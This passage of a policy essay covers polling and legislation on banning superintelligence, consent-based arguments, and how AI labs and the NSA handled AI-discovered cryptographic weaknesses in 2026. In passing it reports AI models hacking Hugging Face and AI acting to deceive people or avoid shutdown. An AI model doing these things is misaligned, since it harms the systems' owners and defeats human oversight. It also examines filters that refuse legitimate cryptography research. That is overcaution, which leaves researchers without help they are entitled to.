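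The institute was inconsistent about what it wanted to prohibit. In the paragraph above the statement, it describes systems that significantly outperform all humans on "essentially all cognitive tasks", but in its press release it writes "most cognitive tasks". An AI system that beat everyone at two thirds of such tasks would count as superintelligence only under the press release's description.

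The second condition is even vaguer. The institute did not say whether "strong" support means 51% or 80%, whether it must exist in one country or in all of them, or who would measure it. It also did not say what should happen if people changed their minds. A government can close a power station after losing a referendum, but voters might have no way to remove a superintelligence that already existed. A ban that ends as soon as support reaches some level would therefore give too much weight to what could be a brief rise in support.

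Russell described the statement as "simply a proposal to require adequate safety measures". The institute said it wanted to publicise how many experts and public figures oppose a rush, and a short text suits that aim because people can sign it even if they disagree about details. The text would not work as a law, because an official who wanted the ban to continue could always call public support too weak, and one who wanted to end it could commission a favourable poll.

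### What the accompanying poll measured

The institute published a poll at the same time. For *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 American adults online between 29 September and 5 October. Before answering, respondents read a description of "superhuman AI". They read that many researchers expect such systems soon after AI matches human experts, perhaps within weeks, and that supporters expect enormous benefits while critics warn of extreme risks.

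The firm found that 30% of respondents thought nobody should ever develop superhuman AI. About 34% would allow it only after somebody confirmed that it could be controlled and made safe. Together, these groups make up the 64% that campaigners often quote. The firm classed the answers of another 16% as ambiguous, and the remaining 16% were content for businesses to develop it as normal or wanted it developed as fast as possible.

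Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, summed up its survey by saying that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 5% wanted development "as quickly as possible", and he evidently counted everyone else. That 95% includes the undecided and roughly 11% who would leave the matter to ordinary business. The 64% is a fairer figure for opposition, and it is still a clear majority.

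Respondents could support several policies at once. Slow, heavily regulated development was backed by 73%, and an immediate pause until developers prove the technology safe by 64%. Regulating advanced AI like software was more popular than the pause, although the two would be hard to combine. Respondents strongly wanted caution, but they did not settle on one policy. When the firm asked who should decide, international scientific organisations came first and national regulators second, so many of those who want public control may be happy for experts to exercise it.

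### How wording changes the answer

Polls in 2026 found similar unease. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an October survey by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, in which 64% of adults said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right, and 8% said it was too slow. About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while fewer than half said the same about competing with China. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports another October poll, in which more than half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI.

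A person can think AI is moving too fast without wanting a ban. *The AI Safety Majority* reports a June 2026 poll in which the AI Policy Institute, a research and polling group, tested this by making 1,007 likely voters choose between two options at a time.

| Choice offered | Chose the first | Chose the second |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards, or no regulation | 78% | 8% |
| Safety standards, or a ban on more powerful systems | 66% | 21% |
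| A temporary ban, or no regulation | 63% | 17% |

Voters prefer a temporary ban to no rules by almost four to one, but they prefer safety standards to a ban by three to one, so campaigners for a ban and their opponents could each truthfully claim that most voters agree with them.

The most quoted poll of the autumn appears, from its headline result, to have offered no such alternative. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reports a poll by the progressive group Data for Progress on a proposal to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. The article appeared on 10 September, almost two weeks before the sponsors unveiled the bill, so the voters can only have judged a summary. Opinion may also have changed between June and September, because OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face in July.

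Few voters seem to think much about superintelligence. *Proceed with Caution* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that the 1,000 registered voters in a July survey worried most about immediate risks to themselves and their families. Polls are good evidence that Americans want somebody to control AI companies, but weaker evidence about trade-offs, such as how many years of slower medical progress they would accept for a given reduction in danger.

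### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced their bill on 3 September 2026 and unveiled it on 23 September. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would ban developing or deploying superintelligence and pause work on other advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules and begun reviewing models. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty the sponsors compare to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, and companies would face the "corporate death penalty".

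The bill would ban superintelligence permanently. Unlike the 2025 statement, it has no provision for lifting the ban once scientists and the public are satisfied. Voters would have a say only through Congress, which could repeal the law later.

*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, but that it was unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. The bill has not become law, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it if it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Casar told Reason, a libertarian magazine, in November that a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement was a priority for the next Congress. Newsweek reported in early December that Sanders had called AI a "national emergency" in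 the Senate and repeated his demand for a pause and a ban.

### Team Human

The Team Human campaign, which began in October 2026, asks people to sign a call for "a global slowdown through international agreements" on its website, *#TeamHuman*. It cites the 2025 statement and repeats both conditions. It wants governments to track the specialised chips that frontier AI needs, and proposes a watchdog modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries use nuclear material peacefully. The Center for AI Safety plans to deliver the signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels.

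The creators who lead the campaign together have more than 300 million subscribers. This total measures reach rather than support, since one viewer may follow several channels and agree with none of them. The creators signed for different reasons. One was alarmed by the Hugging Face attack, another wanted to protect the environment, and a third was worried about misinformation, so they could all welcome a slowdown but disagree about when it should end.

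### Opponents' reasons

Reason argued in November that the bill would criminalise AI that already exists. This objection is serious because the sponsors' definition covers any system that can "match or exceed" human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or could easily be modified to do so. GPT-4 outscored most human candidates on a simulated bar exam in 2023, and later models do well in many more fields. The bill also bans systems with "precursor" traits. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists these as the ability to help design weapons of mass destruction, to deceive humans, or to modify their own functions. The deception trait is broad enough to include a program that bluffs at poker. A regulator could solve this by setting thresholds and tests, but it would then be deciding much of what the law prohibits.

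President Trump treats AI as a race that America is winning and must not lose to China. In September he told the United Nations that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI. Casar acknowledged that some people, including in the technology industry, object to a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. The bill would direct the government to seek agreements and use export controls, but the American pause would take effect even if neither had succeeded. This is the bill's weakest point if a foreign laboratory is close behind. If American developers are well ahead, a short pause would have fewer drawbacks, and it might make an offer to China more believable.

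Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously but wanted a "more measured approach". He had earlier called on Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, to reach an enforceable and verifiable deal.

Another objection is that a ban would forgo the benefits of superintelligence. In the 2025 poll, 67% of adults thought that solving major scientific problems was a good reason to develop superhuman AI. Supporters of a ban answer that specialised tools can provide most of these benefits, and Casar said that his bill would leave room for medical breakthroughs. The two sides disagree partly about what kind of AI such breakthroughs require. A ban would sacrifice little if good models of proteins and cells are enough to cure cancer, but it would forbid the necessary system if a cure requires AI that can plan and run a whole research programme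 better than any scientist.

### The argument from legitimacy

The 2025 poll and the objections to the bill mostly concern whether a ban would be wise. Supporters also argue that, however well things turn out, nobody may impose a grave risk on other people unless those people consent or a fair procedure authorises it. On this view, building superintelligence would impose such a risk on everyone, and the companies that want to build it should wait because they have neither consent nor authorisation.

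The first premise goes back to John Locke, who argued in *Two Treatises of Government* (1689) that nobody can come under another's political power without consenting. Applied strictly to risk, it forbids too much, because a single objector could block a new technology. If one person in a million objected, there would be about 8,000 objectors worldwide. Cars and power stations would never have been allowed. Robert Nozick recognized this problem in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) and considered letting people take some risks with others' safety if they compensated them. That works for a damaged fence, but a company could not compensate anyone for a catastrophe that killed everybody.

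The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed a more workable rule in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003). Everyone has a right not to be endangered by others, but a fair system of risk-taking that benefits them can override it. Drivers endanger pedestrians, for example, but pedestrians depend on ambulances and deliveries. Superintelligence might pass this test if everyone shared in the gains. A company cannot promise such sharing by itself, because it does not control taxes, welfare or what other countries receive.

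People who think the danger is imaginary will reject the second premise, and Yann LeCun's doubts about current language models would support them. But the argument is stronger against a developer that has itself warned of catastrophe, because that developer can't deny the risk when asked to seek the public's permission.

Companies could answer the third premise by arguing that elected governments know what the companies are building and have not forbidden it, and that citizens of a democracy normally accept that whatever the law does not prohibit is allowed. President Trump has gone further and signed the White House Accord with six companies. However, this default has exceptions. A company may sell a new chair without asking, but it needs a licence for a new drug or a nuclear reactor, because mistakes with those are harder to reverse. Congress has passed no law authorising superintelligence,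 and its failure to ban it may reflect deadlock more than approval. A vote in Congress to permit it under conditions would answer this complaint for Americans, even if most of them disliked the result.

A vote by Americans would not settle the question for anyone else. Americans make up about 4% of the world's population, and a superintelligence that escaped control would affect people in other countries too. In *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), the political theorist Robert Goodin concluded that if everyone affected by a decision should have a vote, then almost everybody should vote on almost everything. No institution can do that, and the nearest substitute is a treaty among governments. But some governments do not answer to their own voters, and giving each one a veto would let one country block a project that all the others wanted. A practical rule might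 require the agreement of states that represent most of the world's people, while accepting that some would be bound against their will.

The argument that developers should wait because they lack the public's permission leaves out the people whom delay would harm. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose that superintelligence would prevent a tenth of these deaths, or 6 million a year, and that a failure would kill all 8 billion people alive. A year's delay would then save more lives on average than it loses if it lowers the chance of failure by more than 0.075 percentage points (6 million divided by 8 billion). If superintelligence would prevent every death, the threshold rises to 0.75 points. These are small reductions, so delay looks worthwhile on this count, provided that people use the year to make the system safer.

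Delay also raises a question of consent. A dying patient might accept a gamble on superintelligence that a healthy 20-year-old would refuse, and a ban makes that choice for the patient. Many philosophers think harming people is worse than failing to help them, which would favour the 20-year-old. But a government that forbids a rescue does more than fail to help, so it should have to justify a long ban, just as it would a risky project.

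If one company waits while its rivals continue, the public may be no safer, as Anthropic argued in June 2026 about a pause. The argument from legitimacy is therefore more persuasive as a demand on governments than as advice to one company. A company that accepted it could still ask lawmakers to create an authorisation procedure and promise to obey a refusal.

### What people would have to know

Consent means little if people don't know what they are accepting. A patient who agrees to an operation should learn its purpose, main dangers and alternatives, but doesn't need to know how to perform it. Developers could likewise tell the public how likely they think a catastrophe is, why experts disagree, who would benefit, and how soon the system might exist, without teaching a rival how to train a model.

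The evidence behind those judgements is harder to share. If Americans had voted in November 2026, they would have had METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace but not most of the best evidence behind it. A small public panel could be shown confidential evidence, as jurors sometimes are, but everyone else would then have to trust the panel.

People also differ in how much they know about AI. When Bryson Gillette tested its respondents on what AI could already do, just under half accurately judged AI's ability to deceive people, and fewer knew that it could act to avoid being shut down. Of those with high scores, 72% opposed building superhuman AI under current conditions, compared with 49% of those with low scores. The high scorers were also older and better educated, so something other than knowledge may explain the gap, and informing people might not increase opposition. Supporters of development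 were unusually likely to describe their own knowledge as advanced or expert.

### Citizens' assemblies and deliberative polls

A deliberative poll is meant to show what people would think if they knew more. Organisers survey a random sample of people, give them balanced material and access to experts, let them talk in small groups, and then survey them again. In October 2023 Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran a deliberative poll with 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States on how AI chatbots should behave, including whether they should draw on a user's past conversations.

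Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, tried a lighter method the same year. They invited about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals, and collected 1,127 statements and 38,252 votes. Anthropic then trained a model on the resulting rules. Participants could influence the model directly, but they mostly voted on short statements without debating them face to face. Belgium used a slower process in 2024, in which 60 randomly selected citizens met over three weekends to discuss AI in the European Union.

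A group of 60 can study a subject closely, but it is too small to measure "strong public buy-in". Even a random sample of that size has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, compared with about 3 points for a sample of 1,000. A worldwide deliberative poll of 1,000 people, chosen in proportion to population, would include roughly 170 from China and 40 from the United States. The poll would need the Chinese government's permission, and some participants might not feel free to contradict their leaders.

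None of the three exercises let participants decide whether a company should build a more powerful system, whereas the Cambridge review board of 1976 advised a council with the power to refuse. Meta and Anthropic asked about products they already intended to offer, and either company could have ignored the answers.

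## Weaknesses in internet cryptography, 2026

In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had to decide what to do about weaknesses their models had found in the mathematics that protects internet traffic. The companies told the American government, which urged a faster move to newer systems but did not name the weak ones. No panel of citizens took part in the decision. The agency most involved was the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects the government's communications. It had first tried in the 1970s to restrain outside research on codes.

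### The dispute of 1977 to 1981

Until the mid-1970s, governments did most of the serious work on codes in secret. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published the idea of public-key cryptography, which lets two people who have never met agree on a secret over an open line. A year later Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of MIT devised RSA, a practical system of this kind. Its security depends on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. A computer can multiply two large prime numbers instantly, but nobody has published a fast way for an ordinary computer to recover them from the result.

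In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee, warned the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers that its members might break arms export law by publishing cryptography research or presenting it at international meetings. He wrote as a private member, and a Senate committee later concluded that he had acted on his own. MIT stopped mailing out copies of the RSA paper while its lawyers considered the matter. Hellman presented his students' papers at a conference that October because a Stanford lawyer thought the university could defend a professor more easily than a student.

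In 1978 the government also imposed a secrecy order on a cipher device that George Davida of the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee wanted to patent, so he risked prison if he discussed it. It withdrew the order within months, after protests. The same year, Justice Department lawyers advised the White House that using the export rules to stop scientists from publishing their own ideas about cryptography would violate the First Amendment. In 1980 Adleman learned that the NSA wanted to fund part of his research in place of the National Science Foundation. He objected because he feared the agency would then control what he could publish.

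The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, wanted an agreement with the universities. The American Council on Education set up a study group of academics and an NSA lawyer, and in February 1981 the group proposed voluntary prepublication review. Authors would send papers to the NSA, which could ask for changes but not require them. Davida, a member of the group, dissented. Some researchers sent in their papers, but the arrangement gradually fell out of use. Breit's committee had reviewed fission papers similarly in 1940, but its members were scientists and a war had begun. Academic cryptography grew quickly in the following decades, and the internet came to depend on it.

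### The July attacks on HAWK and AES

A large quantum computer, which nobody has yet built, could break both RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, the other main public-key system in use. The American standards agency, NIST, has therefore adopted post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics, and is considering more candidates. One candidate was HAWK, a scheme for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message and that nobody has altered it.

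Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (28 July 2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview found a better attack on HAWK in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. Experts had reviewed the scheme for two years without noticing the weakness. The attack halved the effective length of HAWK's keys. For the smallest version, the expected work to recover a key fell from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remained impractical to attack. HAWK's designers could restore its security by doubling the key size, but the scheme would lose much of the efficiency that made it attractive.

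The second attack was on AES, a cipher that protects much of the world's stored and transmitted data. The version Anthropic studied scrambles data in 10 rounds, and cryptographers often test weakened versions with fewer rounds to measure its safety margin. The model's attack on a 7-round version was 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best. It was still impractical, because an attacker would first have to get the target to encrypt about 4 × 10³¹ messages of the attacker's choosing.

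Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and gave advance copies to the American government and industry partners. It then published both papers in full, with code that demonstrates the HAWK attack and a record of the model's reasoning about AES. It also worked with academics in Zurich, Tel Aviv and Berlin to release a collection of ciphers that others could use to test their models. Outsiders can check the HAWK attack by running the code. The AES attack is too large to run, and two Anthropic researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct.

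Anthropic described these as the strongest attacks it had found. It asked what researchers should do if a model found a weakness that immediately affected systems in use, and thought academics, government and industry should all help answer.

### The lattice papers of November

By November, people on social media were speculating that AI companies had secretly broken widely used encryption. The idea did not seem absurd, because AI had recently helped mathematicians make a series of breakthroughs. *Cryptography researchers form new group amid rising speculation* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that prominent cryptographers set up the Cryptography Incident Review Group to advise on how to disclose a break and communicate with the people affected. Its members included Dan Boneh of Stanford, Yael Tauman Kalai and Vinod Vaikuntanathan of MIT, and Matthew Green of Johns Hopkins University. An Anthropic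 engineer shared the group's website because he liked its aims, and had to explain that he was not hinting at anything. Vaikuntanathan wrote on 29 November that some of the rumours were exaggerated and others "flat out wrong".

The next day Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, which uses problems about regular grids of points in many dimensions. NIST's main post-quantum standards, ML-KEM for agreeing on secret keys and ML-DSA for signatures, depend on such problems. One paper described a new attack that would need a quantum computer, and the other three supported the security of some lattice systems. According to The Record's *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026), a computer had checked the proofs.

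Anthropic had shown the results to the review group and the American government before publishing them, as Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds*. In its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the group found that the attack did not break ML-KEM or ML-DSA. It expected the attack to improve, but advised everyone to keep moving to post-quantum cryptography. Anthropic agreed there was no practical danger, but had become somewhat less confident in the standards over the long run. NIST announced on 3 December that it remained confident in them. Some security experts thought Anthropic had caused needless alarm, because quantum computers were still years away from general use.

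Readers who distrusted Anthropic could compare its claims with independent experts' judgement, and specialists could read the papers. METR's readers could not do the same that month, because Anthropic had redacted most of the best evidence about its pace of research.

### The warning of 2 December

Two days after the lattice papers appeared, the NSA (2026) advised the owners, operators and vendors of national security systems to immediately accelerate their move to post-quantum cryptography. It wrote that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", but did not name the companies or the systems.

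On the same day, the NSA also issued a calmer statement with two other American cybersecurity agencies. They judged that the advances did not present "an immediate and widespread threat" to this cryptography, but still wanted industry to upgrade quickly. Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle supported the call. In *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026), a cryptographer at Florida Atlantic University calls such a warning from the NSA "quite rare".

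The two notices are compatible. The NSA was addressing people who run military and intelligence systems, some of which hold secrets for decades and are hard to upgrade. It also had a deadline in mind, since new purchases for these systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027 (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). But the public read both notices at once and could not tell how worried to be.

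Bitcoin's price fell sharply. Its owners authorise payments with elliptic-curve signatures, and the NSA's guidance instructed operators to remove several methods the government does not approve, including some used in cryptocurrencies. Matishak and Martin point out that the NSA did not claim anyone had broken these methods, and that national security systems were never supposed to use them. Investors may have inferred too much from the guidance, but they had little other information.

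On 3 December Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed a new and valid discovery about algorithms in current use. In *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, Martin (2026) reports that the centre had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, would not identify the algorithms and said questions about who had made the discovery should go to the NSA. The prime minister's office agreed with the American assessment that the danger was serious but neither imminent nor pervasive, according to The News International's *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (2026).

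On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement published by Anthropic (2026) that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, were unrelated to the lattice papers, and posed no immediate threat to the public. The companies had reported them promptly to the American government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They would not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. Both would move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by mid-2027, several years earlier than planned.

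### Why the third case was different

| | July | November | December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | HAWK and 7-round AES | Lattice problems behind new standards | Not named |
| In use | No | Increasingly | Yes |
| Obstacle to an attack | Nothing deployed to attack | Needs a quantum computer | Not disclosed |
| Consulted early | HAWK's designers, academics, government, industry | Review group and government | Government |
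| Made public | Papers, code and model's reasoning | Papers and checked proofs | Existence of weaknesses |

In July, criminals had nothing to attack because HAWK was not yet in use. NIST runs open competitions so that researchers can find faults before anyone relies on a scheme, and publishing the HAWK attack served that purpose. In November, the standards were already coming into use, but an attacker would have needed a machine that did not exist. Publication gave cryptographers time to study the problem and, if necessary, choose longer keys or different mathematics.

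The December weaknesses affected systems already in use, and a reader with enough computing power might have been able to exploit them. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the companies had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. Neither the company nor the government could repair all the affected systems before somebody misused the details.

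The government's role also grew. In July and November it was one of several parties that saw the work early, but in December it helped decide what the public would learn. Anthropic had suggested in July that academics should help make such decisions, but in December the companies mentioned consulting only the government.

### What officials asked the laboratories to do

VandeHei reports that the Trump administration and the laboratories had been talking privately since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told officials that they were progressing much faster than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. The administration asked them to pause this work, partly because it feared that China might steal the results.

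On 6 December, Reuters cited two unnamed sources as saying that all three companies had paused AI-powered research on cryptography at the NSA's request (republished by Geo News as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, 2026). One source said Anthropic paused in October, and Google had effectively stopped in November. The NSA was considering three further measures: security clearances for people in the AI industry doing sensitive cryptography work, limits on what commercial users of AI could do, and a requirement that the agency see significant code-breaking results first. Reuters could not establish whether the measures would be compulsory or who would enforce them.

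On 8 December the NSA rejected reports that it had asked companies to pause research (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). It said its work with them protected their research and staff from foreign spies, and denied trying to slow technological progress. Part of the disagreement may be about words, since officials could regard a halt to one line of research as protecting it. But several news organisations, relying on unnamed sources, had reported requests to pause. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also said on a podcast that the government had "correctly" decided that it should determine how such work proceeds and "who sees what when". His remark does not prove there was a pause, but it is hard to reconcile with a purely protective role.

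VandeHei adds that the NSA sometimes delays the release of models and the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime" but approves of the cooperation over encryption. The officials may have made good decisions, but the White House Accord created no legal duties, and a company or researcher would have had no obvious way to challenge an unpublished request. In 1978, the Justice Department's lawyers could at least assess the export rules, because those rules were written down.

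### The case for withholding the method

A software company can often repair a flaw in weeks, but replacing cryptography takes years. Organisations first have to find where they use it, and some devices cannot be updated. In June 2026 the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026) told federal agencies to replace the cryptography in their most valuable systems by 2030 or 2031, depending on the use. Matishak and Martin give 2035 as the date for replacing the rest. Publishing a practical attack in 2026 would have exposed many of these systems for most of the time before those deadlines.

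Old messages are also at risk. According to the NSA, adversaries are already collecting encrypted information in the hope of reading it later. A patch cannot protect a message that somebody has already copied. The mathematician Michele Mosca expressed the problem as a simple inequality. Let *x* be the number of years for which information must stay secret, *y* the number of years needed to replace the old system, and *z* the number of years until an enemy can break it. Some information will be exposed if

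*x* + *y* > *z*.

If a hospital's records must stay private for ten years and the hospital needs four years to change its systems, the old cryptography has to stay secure for fourteen years. Signatures are less of a problem here, because a forger gains little by breaking a signature system that nobody trusts any more.

There is a precedent for withholding an attack. IBM researchers discovered a technique called differential cryptanalysis in 1974, while designing the cipher that became the American standard DES. They strengthened the cipher against it and, after talking to the NSA, kept the technique secret. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published it in about 1990, so for about sixteen years DES users were protected against an attack they had never heard of. However, IBM could build the defence into DES before anyone used it, while in 2026 thousands of organisations had to add defences themselves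 and would not have started without a warning.

The secret is also unlikely to last sixteen years this time. Anthropic and OpenAI each found weaknesses within months, although they have not said whether they found the same ones. Reuters cites estimates that China's models are 90 days behind America's. If another laboratory needs six months or a year to make a similar discovery, withholding the method will protect the companies' systems, which should have changed their cryptography by mid-2027, but not an agency that changes in 2031. A short delay may still be worthwhile, because a few large companies run much of the internet and can protect many of its users by moving early. By Shevlane and Dafoe's standards, withholding the method is most useful here for gaining time, so its value depends on how quickly organisations change their systems.

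### The case for saying more

Outsiders could not check the December warning and had to rely on the word of two companies and the American and British governments. The British confirmation is useful evidence that the weaknesses exist, but little evidence of how severe they are. The companies could have asked the review group for a public opinion, as Anthropic had done a few days earlier. They might also have demonstrated the attack on a published puzzle, for instance by recovering a key that cryptographers had set as a challenge. That would have proved the attack worked without explaining the method, but it would also have identified the algorithm. An attack that needs enormous computing power may also work only on a puzzle too small to show whether the danger is real.

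A warning without details was also harder to act on. An organisation with ten years of old equipment has to choose what to replace first, and would choose better if it knew which systems were most exposed. The companies could reply that everyone should move to the new standards whichever algorithm was weak, which is a fair answer for an organisation that can replace everything at once.

Otto's article wrongly connected the NSA's warning with Anthropic's lattice papers, an understandable guess two days after their publication. The new standards are based on lattices, so readers who believed that the government was alarmed about lattices might have postponed the move to those standards, which the NSA wanted to speed up. Whitehouse corrected the mistake the next day, and the companies did so on 5 December. Officials could have prevented it with one sentence that would not have helped an attacker.

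Because officials were silent, people guessed at what was being withheld, as Flerov had when he noticed the missing physics papers in 1942. On 7 December the New York Times identified elliptic-curve cryptography as an area of concern. By then the Financial Times had reported that the findings did not break RSA-2048, a common form of RSA. The NSA had recommended larger RSA keys as a stopgap for systems that could not yet change, which suggested that RSA was not its main worry. If these reports are right, the public knew roughly where the problem lay within five days. Attackers had access to the same reports, so by then the official silence mainly deprived defenders of a reliable account.

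Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who has won the Turing Award, objected more broadly in *Fortune* on 4 December that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Anthropic and OpenAI quoted her approvingly the next day to explain why they look for weaknesses. Her argument supports that search, but it also counts against the pause that officials had reportedly requested. The companies' position is consistent if they want to continue the research and withhold only the dangerous results, but less so if they have stopped. One of Reuters' sources said Anthropic had already lost nearly two months to the pause. The independent security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that foreign companies would freely do what Americans could not, because "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math".

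The NSA is also an awkward choice as the main recipient of such discoveries. It says it does both foreign intelligence and cybersecurity, so it has reason to exploit a weakness in widely used encryption as well as to fix it. Castro (2026), of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, gives historical reasons for distrust in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, an encryption device for which government agencies would have held spare keys. Researcher Matt Blaze found a serious flaw in it, and the government eventually abandoned the plan. In 2013 documents leaked by Edward Snowden revealed that the NSA had secretly worked to weaken cryptography, including a NIST standard for generating keys, which NIST later withdrew. Castro concludes that open research and responsible disclosure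 make encryption safer, and that restricting researchers could leave the government itself more exposed.

The NSA told the world in December to replace the affected systems, which gives some support to its defenders. An agency that mainly wanted to exploit the weaknesses would have had little reason to do that. But the NSA could still read messages it had already collected, and outsiders cannot know how it weighed that benefit when it advised the companies on what to publish. Sharing the details confidentially with an independent panel would reduce this concern, though a few more people could then leak them.

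The December arrangement also lacks a date for publishing the method. The usual 90 days for a software flaw would be far too short. The companies could name the algorithm once the main browsers and cloud services have switched to a replacement. They could publish the method once an agreed share of critical systems has also switched, or sooner if somebody else discovers it. This schedule would make the secrecy temporary without encouraging attacks on systems that nobody has had time to replace.

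### Limits on using Claude for cryptography

On 8 December Anthropic changed its usage policy to forbid customers from using Claude to look for new or better attacks on common cryptography, or to solve the hard mathematical problems that keep such systems secure. *Anthropic bans Claude from breaking encryption* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that filters enforce the rule on Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish explained that AI's abilities in mathematics and cryptography were improving rapidly and that "our safeguards need to keep pace", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic bans Claude from developing new ways to crack encryption* (2026).

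Customers can still use Claude to add encryption to an app or find bugs in cryptographic code. But Anthropic acknowledges that the filters may block some legitimate work, including designing new cryptography and doing research in number theory. The filters apply even to members of its Cyber Verification Program, which relaxes other safeguards for approved security professionals. Members can therefore get help with exploiting a software flaw but not with looking for new attacks on a standard cipher.

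Anthropic expects the filters to affect less than 0.006% of sessions on its Opus model. Research-level cryptography is also rare, so the filters could still affect a large share of the sessions that involve it. If one session in 10,000 does, the filters could interrupt almost 60% of those sessions and still affect less than 0.006% of the total. A better measure would be the share of cryptographers' legitimate requests that the filters refuse.

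In *Un cri de cœur chiffré*, Grubbs (2026), a cryptographer at the University of Michigan, considers the safety concerns legitimate but thinks broad restrictions would be a disaster for public research. Colleagues had already told him that their ordinary academic requests were failing, including some that the same models would have helped with weeks before. He expects large companies to negotiate exceptions that small firms and independent researchers will not get. Students may choose to study outside the United States, and some cryptographers may move to AI companies and work in secret. In the short run, engineers could also lose help understanding the new weaknesses and designing replacements.

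His concern about replacements is well founded, because Anthropic's filters cover attacks on the post-quantum standards as well as on older systems. Everyone is now moving to those standards, and cryptographers trust a standard only after many people have tried and failed to break it. Anthropic made the same argument in a July post, and that month it also helped release a set of ciphers for testing AI. If outsiders can no longer use the strongest models for this work, a flaw in the new standards may stay hidden until an adversary finds it. The restriction is easier to defend for the older systems, where more testing would mostly produce attacks on flaws that nobody can quickly fix.

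In 1981 the NSA had to persuade professors to send in each paper, and any professor could refuse. The new limits affect researchers before they have anything to publish, and a handful of companies can impose them on most of the field. According to Grubbs, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, went further on the day Anthropic changed its policy, suggesting that perhaps only governments and national laboratories should have some of the most dangerous AI abilities, including code-breaking. Researchers could still use open-weight models, though these are some months behind the best closed ones. Anthropic could keep more of the benefit of outside testing by giving academic cryptographers access to a version without the filters, on condition that they report any serious break before publishing it. The Cryptography Incident Review Group could help choose them, so that neither Anthropic nor the NSA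 alone decided who got access.
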